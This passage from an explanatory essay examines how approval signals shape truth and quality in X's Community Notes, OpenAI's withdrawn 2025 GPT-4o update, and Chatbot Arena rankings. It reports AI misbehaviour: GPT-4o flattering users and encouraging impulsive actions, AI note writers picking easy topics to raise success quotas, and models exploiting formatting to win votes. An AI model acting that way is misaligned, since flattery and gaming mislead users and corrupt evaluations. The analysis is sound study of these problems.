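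Volunteers on Community Notes may write notes saying that a post is accurate, but a rule in X's published code prevents these from appearing, however good their ratings are. Volunteers wrote 2,981 such notes about the posts in Wack and Warren's sample. Raters called them helpful in 60.6 per cent of ratings, compared with 50.0 per cent for notes that flagged a post as misleading. If many people wrongly doubt a true post about a sound bridge, Community Notes cannot show them a note saying that the post is true.

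Notes also take time. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health and found that the first note typically came 10.4 hours after the post, and a verdict on it followed 7.2 hours later. Nearly 88 per cent of the notes never collected enough votes for any verdict. Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026) cites a study of 237,180 posts that received notes, along with their reposts. The study found that notes reduce a post's spread once they appear, but often appear after it has spread most widely.

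### What agreement between camps is evidence of

Likes from both camps are better evidence that a note is true than the same number of likes from one camp, because people are inclined to reject notes that attack their own side. Suppose 60 per cent of the council's critics and 10 per cent of its supporters like a false note attacking it, while 80 per cent of critics and 50 per cent of supporters like a true one. If raters judge independently, likes from two critics multiply the odds that the note is true by 0.64/0.36, or about 1.8. Likes from one critic and one supporter multiply them by 0.40/0.06, or about 6.7.

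However, the viewpoint factor removes only appeal that divides the raters. Anything that raises approval equally in both camps goes into the note term, just as truth does. This includes a polite tone, a respectable-looking link, and any mistake the camps share. If everyone has read the builder's false brochure, a note saying the bridge is safe will get a high note term. The note term measures "perceived helpfulness", in the words of *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026).

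A link to a real source can mislead. Poynter (2021) described a note, from before X adopted the formula, that cited a real magazine article but left out that the "conspiracy" in the article was an effort to protect the election. The early algorithm gave the note the highest helpfulness score of any on that post.

The formula can also miss disagreement that doesn't follow the main divide. In the bridge example, if 3 per cent of each camp are engineers who know a note is wrong and everybody else likes it, its note term is still about 0.41, which is high enough for the note to appear. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding another viewpoint scale, but it hardly improved the predictions. *Two Fault Lines* reports that X still uses a single scale in each of its models, although it has added separate models for topics and groups and now rejects notes with a large viewpoint factor.

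The algorithm might even discard the engineers' ratings. The original version ran twice, and between the runs it dropped raters whose early ratings had matched the provisional verdicts less than 66 per cent of the time. This test and a similar one for people who wrote notes removed about half of the raters. The test helps to exclude careless and malicious raters, but it measures agreement with the consensus, so it would also exclude an expert who was often right when the crowd was wrong.

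The opposite problem is that true notes can fail when one camp dislikes them. Renée DiResta, who studies election rumours, built an AI system that writes notes and describes the results in Agents of Influence's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*. Its notes on what causes body odour did well, but raters reacted very badly to notes saying that COVID vaccines are safe or that ivermectin doesn't cure cancer. When influencers claimed that officials had rigged the vote count in a Los Angeles mayoral election, the Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement disputed the claim, but none of the notes correcting it passed. She also cites a July 2026 study in *Science Advances* of 1.9 million notes from 13 countries, which attributed the rating system's weakness on polarising subjects to the design of its algorithm. The absence of a note is therefore very little evidence that a post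 is true.

The raters respond to evidence that other people have gathered. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) found links to professional fact-checkers in 7 per cent of English notes rated helpful but only 1 per cent of those rated unhelpful. On the most hopeful reading of Community Notes, approval follows the truth when someone has checked the facts and the raters are willing to accept the result.

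Some researchers even treat the approved notes as the truth. *CommunityFact* (2026), a test of how well AI models detect misinformation, takes its labels from notes that raters found helpful, and tells the people checking those labels not to overrule a note with outside knowledge. A high score on this test shows that a model's answers agree with the approved notes, including any that are wrong.

### When writers learn what raters like

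The ranking is built on the assumption that people rate notes on their merits, but some people rate them to get the outcome they want. Columbia Journalism Review reports that a note refuting an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy gained helpful status in about three hours. The account that made the claim then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram followers to vote the note down. About a day later, the note had lost that status. Reporters found at least twenty other such appeals from the same account and one other.

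Writers also adapt to the ratings. X now lets AI systems propose notes, while human raters still decide which appear. *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes a quota that lets an AI writer submit more notes if more of its notes succeed. DiResta's system began writing about health partly to improve its record, since election notes so often fail. Such a quota rewards writers for choosing subjects on which the camps already agree, even if all their notes are true.

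This pressure may be growing. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* links to a report that eight AI systems write half of X's notes. In early 2026, X began testing notes that an AI system drafts and volunteers improve through ratings and suggestions, according to Social Media Today's *X Tests Collaborative AI-Powered Community Notes*. Each revision could add a missing fact or remove a true statement that one camp disliked, and readers could not tell which from the ratings alone.

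### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Community Notes uses approval to choose among existing texts, whereas ChatGPT's developers use it to change how a model writes. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On the night of Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version.

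OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of rewards, including rewards for being correct, being safe and pleasing users. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Changing the weights can have this effect even if no individual reward changes. Suppose the primary reward scores correcting a user 1 point above agreeing, and user feedback scores agreeing 1.5 points above correcting. If the primary reward has 80 per cent of the weight and user feedback has 20 per cent, correcting scores 0.5 points higher overall. With equal weights, agreeing scores 0.25 points higher.

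The update did well on OpenAI's standard pre-release tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update because users in the trial had liked it. The trial correctly showed that users liked the update, as measured by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. But the update had trained the model partly on the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to flatter would be expected to do well in the trial.

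OpenAI has since promised to block releases over problems such as sycophancy and deception, even if user trials go well. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, would give more weight to testers' impressions, and planned an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback. Each of these measures adds some judgment other than an ordinary user's quick reaction.

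In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help where users find out they were misled, as in the simulated shop. It would help less with a man who was wrong in a quarrel but is still glad a year later that ChatGPT took his side.

The episode fits the controlled experiments on sycophancy and shows that sycophancy can get past a large company's tests and reach the public. It is weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model handled memory and recent information. The company did not publish a comparison with a version that lacked the thumbs-up reward, or figures on accuracy before and after the update. The flattering answers also don't show whether the model still represented a user's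 plan as foolish while praising it.

### Ranking chatbots by votes

Public leaderboards use the same kind of approval to compare models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that visitors to Chatbot Arena vote that answer A is better, B is better, they are tied, or both are bad, and learn the models' names only afterwards. A model's reputation therefore can't influence the vote, though any aspect of its manner can. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use to train reward models.

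In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added the style of the answers to this calculation. With length alone, it becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B + g × d)))

where d is the difference in length between the two answers divided by their combined length, and g is the effect of length, which the votes determine. Suppose A beats B 60 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.4 in score. If A's answers are twice as long as B's, d is 1/3. If g turned out to be 1.2, length would contribute 0.4 and account for the whole of A's lead.

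The full version also counted headings, lists and bold type, but length mattered most. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Arena later added emojis and tone, using an AI model to classify the tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time, and neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones slightly more often than not, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. After this change, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 fell, and Claude 3.7 rose. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes another leaderboard, which corrects for loading time as well as length and formatting.

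Correcting for length can remove some substance along with the style, as it can with reward models. Li and colleagues point out that writing out the reasoning can make an answer both longer and better. Separating the effect of length from that of content would require varying the length of answers at random while keeping their content the same. Li and colleagues planned such trials, but their published analysis is observational.

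There is some evidence that votes follow quality. The site's founders reported that users' votes agreed well with those of expert raters, and Poddar and colleagues found that higher-ranked models did better on syllogisms. But a comparison across many models is weak evidence about two models of similar ability, whose order could easily depend on tone and layout. It is even weaker evidence about single answers, since Wen and colleagues' model won more approval after training on Arena votes but was hardly more correct.

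Developers also have a reason to tune their models to win votes. *From Lists to Emojis* finds that language models can climb such rankings by exploiting people's taste for lists, bold text and emojis. Critics of Chatbot Arena reported in 2025 that companies had tested models on it privately and published only selected scores. This can raise a company's rank without improving its models. If ten equally good versions are scored with a typical random error of 10 points, the best score will be about 15 points too high on average.

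The judges change as well. Many models on the site are fixed versions that people have rated for months, so a fall in approval of one of them must come from changes in the voters, their prompts or the rival answers. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* uses these repeated votes to argue that people's standards rise with time. Bradley–Terry scores alone would not reveal this, because they record only differences between models. If voters became twice as strict with every model, the ranking could stay the same.
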